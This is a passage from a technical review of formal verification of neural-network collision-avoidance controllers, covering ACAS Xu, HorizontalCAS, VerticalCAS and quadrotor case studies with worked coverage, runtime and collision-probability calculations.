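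All ten properties are checked one step at a time, so none shows that the drone avoids a collision over a whole encounter. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks".

Julian and Kochenderfer therefore included the motion of both aircraft and proved HorizontalCAS safe under narrow assumptions. They fixed the drone's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, and assumed that the intruder flew straight and the drone turned exactly as advised. They divided the state space into 74.1 million cells and used a verifier to find which advisories each network could give in each cell, which took 227 processor-hours. No sequence of these advisories brought the aircraft closer than 1,046 feet.

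The proof failed when the turn rates could vary slightly, and also when both aircraft had the same speed. Allowing for position errors of up to 5% made the network analysis about a hundred times slower and again prevented a proof. With these errors, many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn after any previous advisory, so the verifier had to consider a drone that kept reversing its turn until the intruder reached it.

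### Twelve days of reachable sets

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) attempted a proof for the original ACAS Xu networks. In its model, both aircraft fly at the same altitude, so only five of the 45 networks are needed. The drone flies at 700 feet per second (about 770 km/h), and the intruder keeps a straight course at 600 feet per second (about 660 km/h).

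An encounter begins when the drone detects the intruder. The researchers assumed a sensor range of 8,000 feet (2.4 kilometres), so the intruder starts on a circle of that radius around the drone, heading inward. They divided the circle into 629 arcs of 80 feet, and the possible headings on each arc into 316 ranges of 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. This gives 629 × 316 = 198,764 cells. The analysis of each cell covers 20 seconds, but ends earlier if the intruder has certainly left the circle.

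For each cell, the software alternates between the motion and the network:

1. It takes a box of states and the advisory in force, and computes boxes that contain every position the intruder can occupy during the next second. It does this in ten short steps to keep the boxes small. If one of them touches the 500-foot circle, the proof fails for this cell.
2. It selects the network that belongs to the advisory in force and bounds its five scores over the box at the start of the second. Every advisory that might have the best score remains possible, and the software follows each of them separately from the next second on.

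The advisory takes effect one second after the measurement, to allow for onboard computing time. Because the boxes in the first step cover the whole second, the proof also rules out collisions between one advisory and the next. Julian and Kochenderfer had checked for collisions only once a second.

If all five advisories remained possible at every step, one box would turn into 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, after 20 seconds. The software therefore merges the closest boxes that share an advisory until at most five are left. Merging limits the runtime, but the wider boxes make false alarms more likely.

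The equations of motion raise a separate doubt. Slides by Claviere and colleagues give them as follows, where x and y are the intruder's position, ψ is its heading relative to the drone's, and u is the drone's turn rate:

x′ = −v_int · sin ψ

y′ = v_int · cos ψ − v_own

ψ′ = −u

The y-axis always points along the drone's heading, so the intruder's x and y coordinates should rotate when the drone turns. The equations omit this rotation. If the software used them as printed, its results describe distorted motion whenever the drone turns.

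### How the coverage formula works

When the proof failed for a cell, the software cut the cell in half along x, y and the heading, which gave 2³ = 8 smaller cells, and analysed each of them. It repeated this once more for the pieces that were still unproved. A piece counts according to its size:

coverage = (100 / K) × (n₀ + n₁/8 + n₂/64)

Here K is the number of original cells, n₀ is the number proved without splitting, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pieces proved after one and two splits.

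Suppose there are 100 cells and the first round proves 80 of them. The other 20 become 160 pieces, of which 100 pass. The remaining 60 become 480 pieces, of which 240 pass.

| Round | Analyses | Proved | Added coverage | Analyses per point of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 100 | 80 | 80 points | 1.25 |
| One split | 160 | 100 | 100/8 = 12.5 points | 12.8 |
| Two splits | 480 | 240 | 240/64 = 3.75 points | 128 |

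The total coverage is 96.25%. The last 3.75 percentage points of that coverage took 480 of the 740 analyses, about a hundred times as many per point as in the first round.

The formula measures the volume of the boxes, which is not quite the same as the share of starting states. Where the circle runs diagonally, an arc crosses its box from corner to corner, so after a split about half of the pieces contain practically no starting positions. A proof for these pieces still adds to the coverage.

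### Where the unproved states lay

The run on ACAS Xu took about 12 days on two 12-core processors and reached 90.3% coverage. The unproved states were concentrated where the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right. Coverage there was around 75%, compared with 85 to 100% elsewhere. A 500-foot stretch of the circle took about 50,000 seconds (14 hours) in these regions and about 1,000 seconds or less elsewhere. About 20 of the slow stretches would add up to the entire 12 days.

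Clavière and colleagues suggest that these encounters are the most critical, more so than those with an intruder directly ahead. They propose using the map to retrain the networks, or to switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved state. They did not search for actual collisions, so it is unknown whether the remaining 9.7% is safe. It may contain network failures, safe states whose boxes grew too wide to prove them safe, and states from which no advisory could prevent a collision.

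At least a few states are of the last kind. If the intruder starts exactly ahead and flies straight at the drone, the two aircraft meet after about six seconds. The first advisory takes effect after one second, and even if the drone then holds a strong turn, it is less than 500 feet to the side when the intruder passes. Full coverage was therefore impossible under these assumptions, although this affects only a narrow range of headings.

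The 90.3% also includes many encounters that were never dangerous. If the drone flies straight, an intruder with a given heading follows a straight line relative to it, and this line passes within 500 feet of the drone from only about 2% of the points on the circle. Since the starting set contains half of all combinations of position and heading, at most 4% of the starting states would lead to a near mid-air collision if the drone never turned. A drone with no collision avoidance would therefore be safe from at least 96% of these states. The networks may do better, but the proof does not show it. A more informative figure would be the share of states proved safe among those in which the drone has to turn.

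### Searching backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found encounters in which the networks fail to prevent a collision. They worked backwards from the collisions and rounded the state before passing it to a network. Rounding limits the number of values that positions, speeds and headings can take, so the software can run the network on each of them instead of bounding its output over a box of inputs. The size and design of the network therefore hardly matter.

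The search begins with all states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart and have no vertical separation, divided into small sets. For each set and each advisory that might have led to it, the software computes exactly where the two aircraft were one second earlier. It then runs the networks on the rounded states in this earlier set and keeps only those for which the networks output that advisory. It repeats both steps for each earlier second. If no earlier states are left, the rounded system cannot reach this collision. If the search reaches states in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the networks are not yet active, the rounded system is unsafe.

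Rounding may itself cause a failure in the rounded system, so the researchers took a starting state from each trail and simulated the encounter with the original networks. If no collision occurred, they refined the rounding and searched again. They proved that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a real collision.

The assumptions favour the networks: the sensors are perfect, the drone follows every advisory immediately, the intruder flies straight, and both aircraft keep a constant speed. The search covers all speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the drone and from 0 to 1,200 for the intruder, as well as encounters in which the aircraft start at different altitudes.

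Bak and Tran first rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. The number of collision sets was

4 positions × 11 drone speeds × 12 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 previous advisories × 2 types of vertical motion = 1,267,200

They never had to work through them all. On a server with 128 virtual processors, they usually found the first real collision in less than a minute.

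### Four collisions

In one of these encounters, the drone flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network advises a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but 56 seconds later the aircraft are 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might prevent the collision. Even without a longer range, a different series of turns would have taken the drone well clear, because the intruder flies straight and the drone had time to travel more than 7,000 feet.

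In the second encounter, an intruder is approaching from behind, but the drone has already left its path. Calculated from the published starting state, the intruder would pass about 4,300 feet away if the drone flew straight. The network instead advises a right turn, which takes the drone back into the intruder's path and reduces the separation to 254 feet. The usual measure of such systems compares the number of near mid-air collisions with and without them over many simulations. Bak and Tran point out that this measure can look good even when the system causes some collisions itself.

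In the third case, the drone flies at 964 feet per second and an intruder reaches its altitude after 75 seconds. The final separation is 498.5 feet, just under the 500-foot threshold for a collision.

The fourth encounter lasts 159 seconds, with the intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. Shortly before the collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. At that moment, the intruder passes directly behind the drone, and its direction relative to the drone jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision.

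Random simulation would rarely have found such cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at equal altitude, which averaged 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters. Another 150 million encounters with changing vertical separation averaged 0.07 per 1.5 million. Most of the failures at equal altitude involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. The slowest intruder in any of them flew at 928 feet per second, far faster than the intruder in the fourth encounter, which flew at 390.

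### What the backward search could prove

Since many failures involved slow drones, Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for drones that fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With finer rounding, the search checked 3.7 million sets in 32 minutes and found no collision. When they tried speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the search found the third encounter.

This proof has two gaps. First, it applies to networks that receive rounded inputs, so the guarantee holds only if the drone rounds its inputs in the same way. Bak and Tran think this could be attractive for certification, despite slightly worse performance. Second, the search checks for collisions only once a second. Two fast aircraft can approach each other at more than 2,000 feet per second, and the collision circle is only 1,000 feet across, so an intruder could fly through it between two checks. Bak and Tran say that larger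 sets could cover the time in between. The 32-minute proof does not include this, but the collisions they found are unaffected.

The table compares the proofs and searches that include the motion of the aircraft. Speeds are in feet per second.

| Study | Drone speed | Intruder speed | Collision check | Result | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer (HorizontalCAS) | 200 | 185 | once a second | proved safe | 227 processor-hours |
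| Clavière and colleagues | 700 | 600 | continuous | 90.3% coverage | 12 days on 24 cores |
| Bak and Tran, fixed speeds | 200 | 185 | once a second | rounded system proved safe | 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors |
| Bak and Tran, fast drone | 1,000–1,200 | 0–1,200 | once a second | rounded system proved safe | 32 minutes on 128 virtual processors |
| Bak and Tran, all speeds | 100–1,200 | 0–1,200 | once a second | real collisions found | usually under a minute to the first |

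Bak and Tran ran the fixed-speed case to compare their method with the HorizontalCAS proof. Their backward search took 60.6 seconds, or about two processor-hours if all 128 virtual processors were busy. On that assumption, it used roughly a hundredth of the computing time of the HorizontalCAS proof, on larger networks. The HorizontalCAS proof, however, covers networks that receive exact inputs.

The 90.3% and the collisions are compatible because the starting states differ. Clavière and colleagues used one pair of speeds and had the drone detect the intruder only when it was 8,000 feet away. In Bak and Tran's encounters, the networks have a range of more than 11 miles and often advise turns for a minute or more before the aircraft meet.

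### Checking only the critical states

In most states, the next advisory makes no difference to safety, because the intruder is far away or flying off. Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, propose leaving these states out. They sort the state space into four groups, always assuming that the intruder does its worst:

- **Safeable:** whatever the drone does now, it can still avoid the intruder on the next step.
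- **Critical:** it can avoid the intruder on the next step only if it chooses the right action now.
- **Unsafe:** no action now can guarantee that the drone will avoid the intruder.
- **Fail:** a collision is happening or inevitable.

A drone in a safeable state can reach an unsafe one only by passing through a critical state and making a mistake there. If the network chooses correctly in every critical state, a drone that starts in any safeable or critical state stays safe. Importance-driven testing uses a similar idea to rank states, but the ranking only sets the order of the tests, whereas the classification here removes most states from the check.

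Genin and colleagues tried this on a simplified two-dimensional game, not on ACAS Xu. Two aircraft fly towards each other at the same horizontal speed and can accelerate only up or down. The intruder tries to hit the drone, but the drone can accelerate a third harder than the intruder. A network with two hidden layers of 16 units each learned to fly the drone by reinforcement learning.

The researchers divided the state space into 23.2 million cubes, of which about 185,000 (0.8%) were critical. The solver proved the network's choice safe in 21,400 of the critical cubes (12%) and found a counterexample in more than 90% of the remaining critical cubes. In a random sample of encounters, 9.9% entered a critical cube.

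The method reduced the number of cubes to check by a factor of 125, but the network failed the check. Its failure rate is little evidence about ACAS Xu, since the network was small and learned differently. The 21,400 proved cubes also don't amount to the kind of partial coverage that Clavière and colleagues report, because a proof for one critical cube covers only the next action. The drone may then enter another critical cube where the network chooses wrongly. A guarantee for the whole flight requires every reachable critical cube to pass.

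Julian and Kochenderfer had found a similar boundary for HorizontalCAS. They asked how close the intruder could be when the networks first took control. The proof succeeded when the drone could still have flown straight for 24 seconds without coming within 2,000 feet of the intruder, but failed when that time was 20 seconds. Advisories given before the 24-second point are not needed for safety, so Julian and Kochenderfer suggest using larger cells in those regions to save time.

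### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent research still uses ACAS Xu, often for questions other than whether a whole encounter is safe. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) again examines single outputs of the 45 networks. It computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a network violates a property, rather than a yes-or-no answer. One comparison method timed out on every ACAS Xu network tested.

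Other researchers are looking for alternatives to the networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the tables as decision diagrams, which represent the advice as branching yes-or-no questions, and compares them with networks and tables on embedded computers. The horizontal tables alone still take up several gigabytes. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) compares ACAS Xu with a controller that repeatedly plans ahead, using information about where the intruder intends to fly.

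Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues also study complete encounters in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*. Much like Clavière and colleagues, they alternate between a network verifier (nnenum) and a tool that computes how the aircraft move (Verse).

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) addresses certification, using the open-source HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart, VerticalCAS, as test cases. It notes that a wrong advisory can direct an aircraft towards the intruder, the same danger that Bak and Tran found in their second encounter.

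## VerticalCAS: how much of the state space the tests reach

The ACAS Xu networks only advise turns. VerticalCAS, an open-source research model that Julian and Kochenderfer published with HorizontalCAS, advises an aircraft to climb or descend. They modelled it on an early version of ACAS Xa, the variant for large crewed aircraft. A human pilot carries out its advice, so it is not a drone autopilot. *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)*, a documentation page for the verification tool JuliaReach, describes such systems as compulsory on commercial aircraft. Researchers use VerticalCAS as a stand-in because some of the real systems are not public.

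The state has five variables: the intruder's altitude relative to the aircraft, the vertical speeds of both, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. Every second, the system issues one of nine advisories: "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend", or one of six instructions to climb or descend at a minimum rate. It uses a separate network for each previous advisory. Together, the nine networks take up 103 kilobytes, compared with 1.22 gigabytes for the table they replace, and they give the same advice as the table 94.9% of the time. The hazard is again a near mid-air collision, which a vertical separation of 100 feet is enough to avoid.

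### 2,001 visited cells

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data to cover the whole *operational design domain*, meaning all the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. It doesn't prescribe how to measure this. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to do it and try it on VerticalCAS. They divided each variable into equal bins:

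| Variable | Range | Bins | Bins after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine advisories | 9 | 1 |

This gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues then merged all the previous advisories into one bin, because these advisories are used to keep the advice consistent and don't describe the positions of the aircraft. They also reduced the intruder's vertical speed to a single bin, because the intruder flies level in all their scenarios. That left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells.

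They excluded two groups of cells as irrelevant to safety. The first contains states in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to meet in time. If the aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, the largest relevant difference in altitude with τ seconds left is

h_max(τ) = the smaller of 1,500 feet and 100 feet + 53.3 · τ

With 10 seconds left, for example, the altitude limit is 633 feet, and beyond about 26 seconds it excludes nothing. The second rule excludes states in which the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's altitude. Together, the two rules removed 60.2% of the cells and left 76,416. A simple count suggests that the second rule removes about half of all cells and the altitude limit about a fifth of the rest.

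The test data came from the group's earlier simulations and contained 1.97 million recorded states. These states visited 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 relevant ones (2.62%), so more than two thirds of the visited cells were ones the researchers consider irrelevant. Spread evenly, the recorded states would have put about 25 in every relevant cell, but they were concentrated in a small part of the grid, with an average of about 300 per visited cell. Stefani and colleagues had expected low coverage because the simulations were not designed to cover the grid. They consider the list of unvisited cells more useful, since engineers can turn each one into a new test flight.

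### Are the cuts justified?

The altitude limit is sound as long as the intruder flies level and the aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, but VerticalCAS allows up to 6,000. The limit also applies only to the moment when the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that an intruder flying in the same direction at the same speed may stay close after that. For example, the limit excludes a state in which the aircraft are 700 feet apart in altitude 5 seconds before they lose horizontal separation, but they could still meet 10 seconds after losing it.

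Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is riskier, because whether they keep moving apart depends on the network. If an aircraft is 150 feet below the intruder and descending, and the network tells the pilot to climb, the aircraft may fly back towards the intruder. A safety test should look for this mistake, but the rule excludes the state in which it would start.

Merging the previous advisories is the hardest simplification to justify, because the previous advisory determines which of the nine networks is used. A visit to a cell after "clear of conflict" tests only one of the nine.

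The differences between these networks can be large. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) checked a related set of vertical-advice networks against rules that other researchers had already proved safe for vertical collision avoidance. If a network always satisfies these rules, its advice never leads to a collision, however long the flight lasts. They left "clear of conflict" out of the analysis. With a level intruder, the networks used after a "do not climb" or "do not descend" advisory passed, in about 20 minutes each. The six used after an instruction to climb or descend all failed. Mapping their failures took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network and produced between 5,259 and 49,428 failing regions. In one example, the network first advises a climb and then reverses to a strong descent, and a near mid-air collision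 follows six seconds later. Merging the previous advisories would put states with a safe network and states with a failing one into the same cell.

Fixing the intruder's vertical speed causes the same problem. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found failures even in the two networks that had passed.

Without the merging, coverage would have been far lower, at most about 0.1%. Since the intruder always flew level, the 6,455 visited cells correspond to at most 6,455 × 9 = 58,095 of the original 55 million. Stefani and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say they kept it small to make the procedure easy to follow.

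### What a single visit shows

A cell counts as covered once a recorded state falls into it, even if the flight ended in a collision. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage "necessary but not sufficient for safety".

With tested coverage, a successful flight doesn't prove that the rest of its cell is safe, and each cell here spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second. Even the same starting state could be unsafe with another pilot, who may respond more slowly or less strongly to the same advice.

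### The same state with two different pilots

The 2026 results of ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools, show the effect of the pilot (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). In the VerticalCAS task, the aircraft is 129 to 133 feet above a level intruder and descending towards its altitude at one of four speeds. It must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for the next ten one-second steps.

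The rules let the pilot choose between several accelerations, which after "do not descend", for example, are 8.05, 9.4 and 10.7 feet per second squared upwards. The requirement should hold for every choice, but some tools can't follow all of them efficiently, so the organisers allow two simpler versions. In one, the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. In the other, the pilot always picks the one that takes the aircraft closer to the intruder.

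| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified | verified |
| 22.5 | verified | falsified |
| 25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 | falsified | falsified |

Two tools ran all eight cases and agreed on every verdict. None of the runs took longer than 0.39 seconds. A third tool ran only the cases with the middle acceleration and got the same results in at most 0.022 seconds.

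A hand calculation shows that, for the same network and starting state, the verdict at 22.5 feet per second can depend on the acceleration used. The aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, and the network immediately advises "do not descend". With the middle acceleration, the aircraft is 111 feet above the intruder after one second and 103 feet after two, and then starts to gain height again. With the weakest acceleration, it is 110.5 feet above after one second, 100.1 after two and 97.7 after three, which breaks the requirement.

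Julian and Kochenderfer had found the same dependence in a much larger part of the state space. They divided altitudes within 3,000 feet of a level intruder into 653,600 cells and computed the possible advisories for every cell in 5.5 processor-hours. If the pilot responded to every alert with exactly the expected acceleration, the aircraft were always at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. The guaranteed distance fell to 101 feet when the acceleration could differ from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, and the proof failed when it could differ by up to 6.

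The proof also failed when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late. A pilot still following an old instruction to climb may pass the intruder's altitude just as the network advises a descent. The network then reverses its advice, the pilot responds late again, and this can continue until the aircraft meet. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by preventing the system from reversing its advice a second time.

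The ARCH-COMP verdicts cover a very small part of the state space. All the flights start with the same previous advisory and with 25 seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. On the grid of Stefani and colleagues, the starting states would lie in four of the 76,416 relevant cells, or 0.005%. Within each cell, these states cover 4 of the 30 feet of altitude and a single vertical speed.

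The flights also end about 15 seconds before the two aircraft would lose horizontal separation. A falsified case therefore shows that the aircraft came too close to the intruder's altitude, not that a near mid-air collision occurred. A verified case doesn't show that the two will be safely apart in altitude when they lose horizontal separation.

### A collision probability for every cell

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) calculates the risk of a collision with VerticalCAS by giving each pilot response a probability, instead of fixing the response. The calculation keeps all five variables, including the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advisory.

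The pilot responds one second late. After an alert, the pilot has a 50% chance of accelerating as expected, a 30% chance of accelerating more strongly, and a 20% chance of accelerating in the wrong direction. The intruder accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all, with equal probability.

In the first of the method's two stages, a network verifier determines which advisories are possible in each cell. The software starts with one cell for the entire state space and splits every cell with more than one possible advisory until it reaches a minimum size. To save time, the software checks the corners of a cell first. If they produce different advisories, it can split the cell without calling the verifier. This stage took 656 seconds for the full model, compared with an estimated 16,000 seconds for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

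The cells then become the states of a Markov decision process, and the possible advisories become its actions. Cells in the hazard set get the value 1. For any other cell c, the software computes an upper bound on the probability of a near mid-air collision:

F(c) = the largest value, over the advisories possible in c, of Σ pᵢ · Fᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations, and Fᵢ is the highest bound among the cells that the aircraft might reach under that combination. If a combination has a probability of 0.5 and may lead to cells with bounds of 0.02 and 0.10, it adds 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, even if nearly every state in c leads to the cell with the bound of 0.02. The bound can therefore be much too high.

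To reduce this error, the software also splits cells during the calculation wherever the bounds of the possible next cells differ by more than a set threshold. Katz and colleagues measured the effect of this splitting using a smaller version of the problem, in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. The last column gives the highest bound for any state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation.

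| Threshold for splitting | Cells | Time on five cores | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no further splitting | 340,000 | 157 seconds | 100% |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 seconds | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 seconds | 37.2% |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 seconds | 3.05% |
| 0.005, also applied to differences between advisories | 12 million | 6,336 seconds | 2.68% |

The networks and the pilot are the same in every row, so the bound falls from 100% to 2.68% only because the calculation improves. The last refinement quadrupled the runtime and lowered the bound by less than half a percentage point. A uniform grid at the smallest cell size would have needed 236 million cells.

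Analyzing the full model took about 10 days on nine processor cores. From any state 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, the probability of a near mid-air collision is at most 6.05%. This bound comes from the worst cell, where both aircraft are descending steeply and the intruder is about 660 feet below. When both fly level and the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", the bound is 4.73%. If the limit were 5%, as in the task with the drone in wind, these level encounters would count as safe and the worst cell would be undetermined.

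Katz and colleagues also simulated 1,000 flights from each of various starting states. The high-risk regions were similar to those in the calculation but slightly smaller, which suggests that the bounds are fairly tight. The 6.05% bound assumes a pilot who accelerates in the wrong direction a fifth of the time, so it is not a forecast for real flights. The risk map is also useful during development, and early in the project it revealed an error in how the researchers had generated the networks.

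## A six-variable quadrotor: splitting the starting region

Before verifying a network on a full drone model, researchers often try a simpler quadrotor whose state has only six variables, three positions and three velocities. The commands are the pitch angle θ, the roll angle φ and the thrust τ, given as the acceleration it produces. With g = 9.81 m/s² for gravity, the accelerations in the three directions are

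x″ = g · tan θ

y″ = −g · tan φ

z″ = τ − g

In this model, the drone can switch instantly from leaning left to leaning right. A real quadrotor has to rotate first, so the full model needs twelve variables.

Researchers have built two verification problems on the small model. In one, a network follows a planned path by choosing from eight fixed commands. In the other, a network imitates a controller that plans ahead, and can output any tilt and thrust within limits. Both proofs cover only flights from a small starting region, and the size of that region strongly affects the runtime.

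### Eight commands and a margin of 32 centimetres

In *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018), a quadrotor follows a point that moves along a planned path past obstacles. The network receives the drone's position relative to this point and its velocity. It sets each of the two tilt angles to 0.1 or −0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and the thrust to 7.81 or 11.81 m/s², which gives 8 possible commands. Every command accelerates the drone at about 1 m/s² along each horizontal axis and at 2 m/s² up or down, so the drone stays near the path by switching between commands.

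The state is unsafe if the drone is more than 0.32 metres from the moving point in any of the three directions. This is stricter than a ban on collisions, since most places 0.32 metres off the path contain no obstacle. The drone must stay within this limit for 30 control steps. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which later used the same problem, describes the path as a zigzag that the point follows for six seconds, at no more than 0.25 m/s in each direction.

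An earlier method for such controllers simulated the hardest path to follow and used the largest deviation as a limit for all other paths. That limit holds only for flights from a single starting state. Ivanov and colleagues instead fixed the path and proved safety for a range of starting positions.

Their tool, Verisig, converts the network into a moving system. Each hidden unit applies the function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. For a unit with input s, let g(t) = tanh(t · s). Then g starts at 0, follows the equation

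g′ = s · (1 − g²)

and reaches tanh(s) at t = 1. With s = 1, for example, it climbs from 0 to 0.76. A whole layer can therefore be treated as a short motion, and a layered network as a series of them. Flow\*, an existing program that computes reachable sets for moving systems, can then handle the network and the drone together.

### Why fixed commands multiply the paths

Suppose a box of states lies across the boundary between "lean left" and "lean right". A network with a continuous output would change the tilt gradually across the box, and the verifier could continue with one slightly wider box. With fixed commands, the box splits into two groups whose accelerations differ by 2 m/s². After one step of 0.2 seconds, their speeds differ by about 0.4 m/s. A single box around both groups would contain all the speeds in between, which no real flight has, and would soon be too wide for the verifier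 to prove anything.

Flow\* must therefore follow every group separately, and the number of groups can grow at each step, as it can with the advisories of ACAS Xu. In the worst case, where all eight commands are possible at every step, 30 steps give 8³⁰, or about 10²⁷, sequences. Even if a box splits in two at only ten of the 30 steps, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences to check. Ivanov and colleagues say that this branching, more than the number of variables, made the quadrotor harder to verify than their other example, a car with two state variables. They suggest that a future version could save time by skipping states it has already verified.

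The starting region was a 10 by 10 centimetre square around the moving point. The researchers divided it into sixteen 2.5 by 2.5 centimetre boxes and proved all of them safe. The table gives the time for each box in minutes. The columns and rows show where the drone starts relative to the point.

| y offset | x from −5 to −2.5 cm | x from −2.5 to 0 cm | x from 0 to 2.5 cm | x from 2.5 to 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
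| −5 to −2.5 cm | 46 | 36 | 42 | 15 |
| −2.5 to 0 cm | 31 | 19 | 27 | 15 |
| 0 to 2.5 cm | 23 | 16 | 17 | 11 |
| 2.5 to 5 cm | 59 | 42 | 36 | 18 |

Nine of the 16 boxes took less than 30 minutes each, and all 16 together took seven and a half hours. The slowest box took five times as long as the fastest. The boxes are the same size and share the same network and path, so the difference depends only on where the drone starts. The slow boxes most likely straddled more of the boundaries between commands.

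The proof covers 100% of the starting region, but the region is very thin because the drone always starts at exactly the planned height with zero velocity. The proof doesn't apply if the drone starts a millimetre higher, is already drifting or takes time to tilt. If the tilt reversed a tenth of a second late, the drone's speed would be 0.2 m/s off the model's prediction after a single command.

### From half an hour to 13 seconds

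In 2023, Wang and colleagues repeated the proof for one of the 16 boxes, with x from −5 to −2.5 centimetres and y from −2.5 to 0. Verisig had taken 31 minutes on that box. They ran three tools on a computer with a six-core processor and 16 GB of memory.

| Tool | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | safe | 13.1 seconds |
| Verisig 2.0 | safe | 961.4 seconds |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow\* | undecided | 10,854 seconds |

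The four other tools in their comparison couldn't handle the problem at all, because the drone switches between fixed commands.

POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 both use *Taylor models*, which describe roughly where a drone will be as a function of where it started. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial in the starting state and a small interval for the remaining error. The combination with α,β-CROWN passes only a range of possible commands from the network to the motion calculation, so it loses the connection between each state and its command, as the simple verifier did in the drone and wall example.

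This loss compounds over several steps. Suppose a drone is between 0 and 1 metre off its path, and the controller always corrects half of the error. The true error afterwards is between 0 and 0.5 metres. A verifier that tracks only the ranges of the error (0 to 1) and the correction (0 to 0.5) has to combine the smallest error with the largest correction, and the largest error with no correction. The result is a range from −0.5 to 1, three times as wide as the true one. The next step starts from this wider range, so the excess grows. Wide boxes also take longer to process, which helps explain why the undecided run was the slowest.

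If the other 15 boxes took about as long as this one, POLAR-Express would need three and a half minutes for the whole square. But Wang and colleagues tested only this box, and Verisig's times suggest that some of the others are harder.

### A network that imitates a planner

The other problem comes from *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020). Its network learned to copy a *model predictive controller*, which plans the next 30 steps by optimisation, carries out the first step and then plans again. Planning at every step takes a lot of computation during flight, and a small network that replaces the planner needs much less. The network has six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and three outputs. It learned from 4,531 states, each paired with the planner's command.

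The tilt can range up to 20 degrees and the thrust from 0 to 2g. Hu and colleagues treat tan θ and tan φ as the commands, which makes the equations of motion linear, although the network remains nonlinear.

The drone starts near x = 4.7, y = 4.7 and z = 3 metres, flying at about 0.95 m/s towards a limit at x = 5. The starting region is an ellipsoid that extends 5 centimetres from its centre in each position coordinate and 1 centimetre per second in each velocity component. The drone must reach a goal region within one second, or ten steps, without passing the limit. The goal region has x between 3.7 and 4.1, y between 2.5 and 3.5 and z between 1.2 and 2.6.

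To prove this, Hu and colleagues replaced each hidden unit with conditions that its input s and output r always satisfy:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ s and r² = s · r

A unit meets all three conditions only if it passes a positive input on unchanged or turns a negative one into zero. The method multiplies the conditions for all units by adjustable weights and adds them up. The sum also allows some commands that the network never gives, so the resulting set is an over-approximation. Solving a *semidefinite program*, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can handle, then gives a small ellipsoid that contains every possible next state. This ellipsoid is the starting region for the next step. After ten steps, the ellipsoid lay inside the goal region, and none of the ellipsoids crossed the limit at x = 5.

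As printed, the requirements also include a speed limit of 1 m/s in every direction, which the drone can't meet. Even from the nearest possible starting position, y = 4.65, it has to travel 1.15 metres in one second to reach y = 3.5. The proof can therefore cover only the goal and the position limits.

Hu and colleagues don't report how long the quadrotor proof took.

### Looser sets in less time

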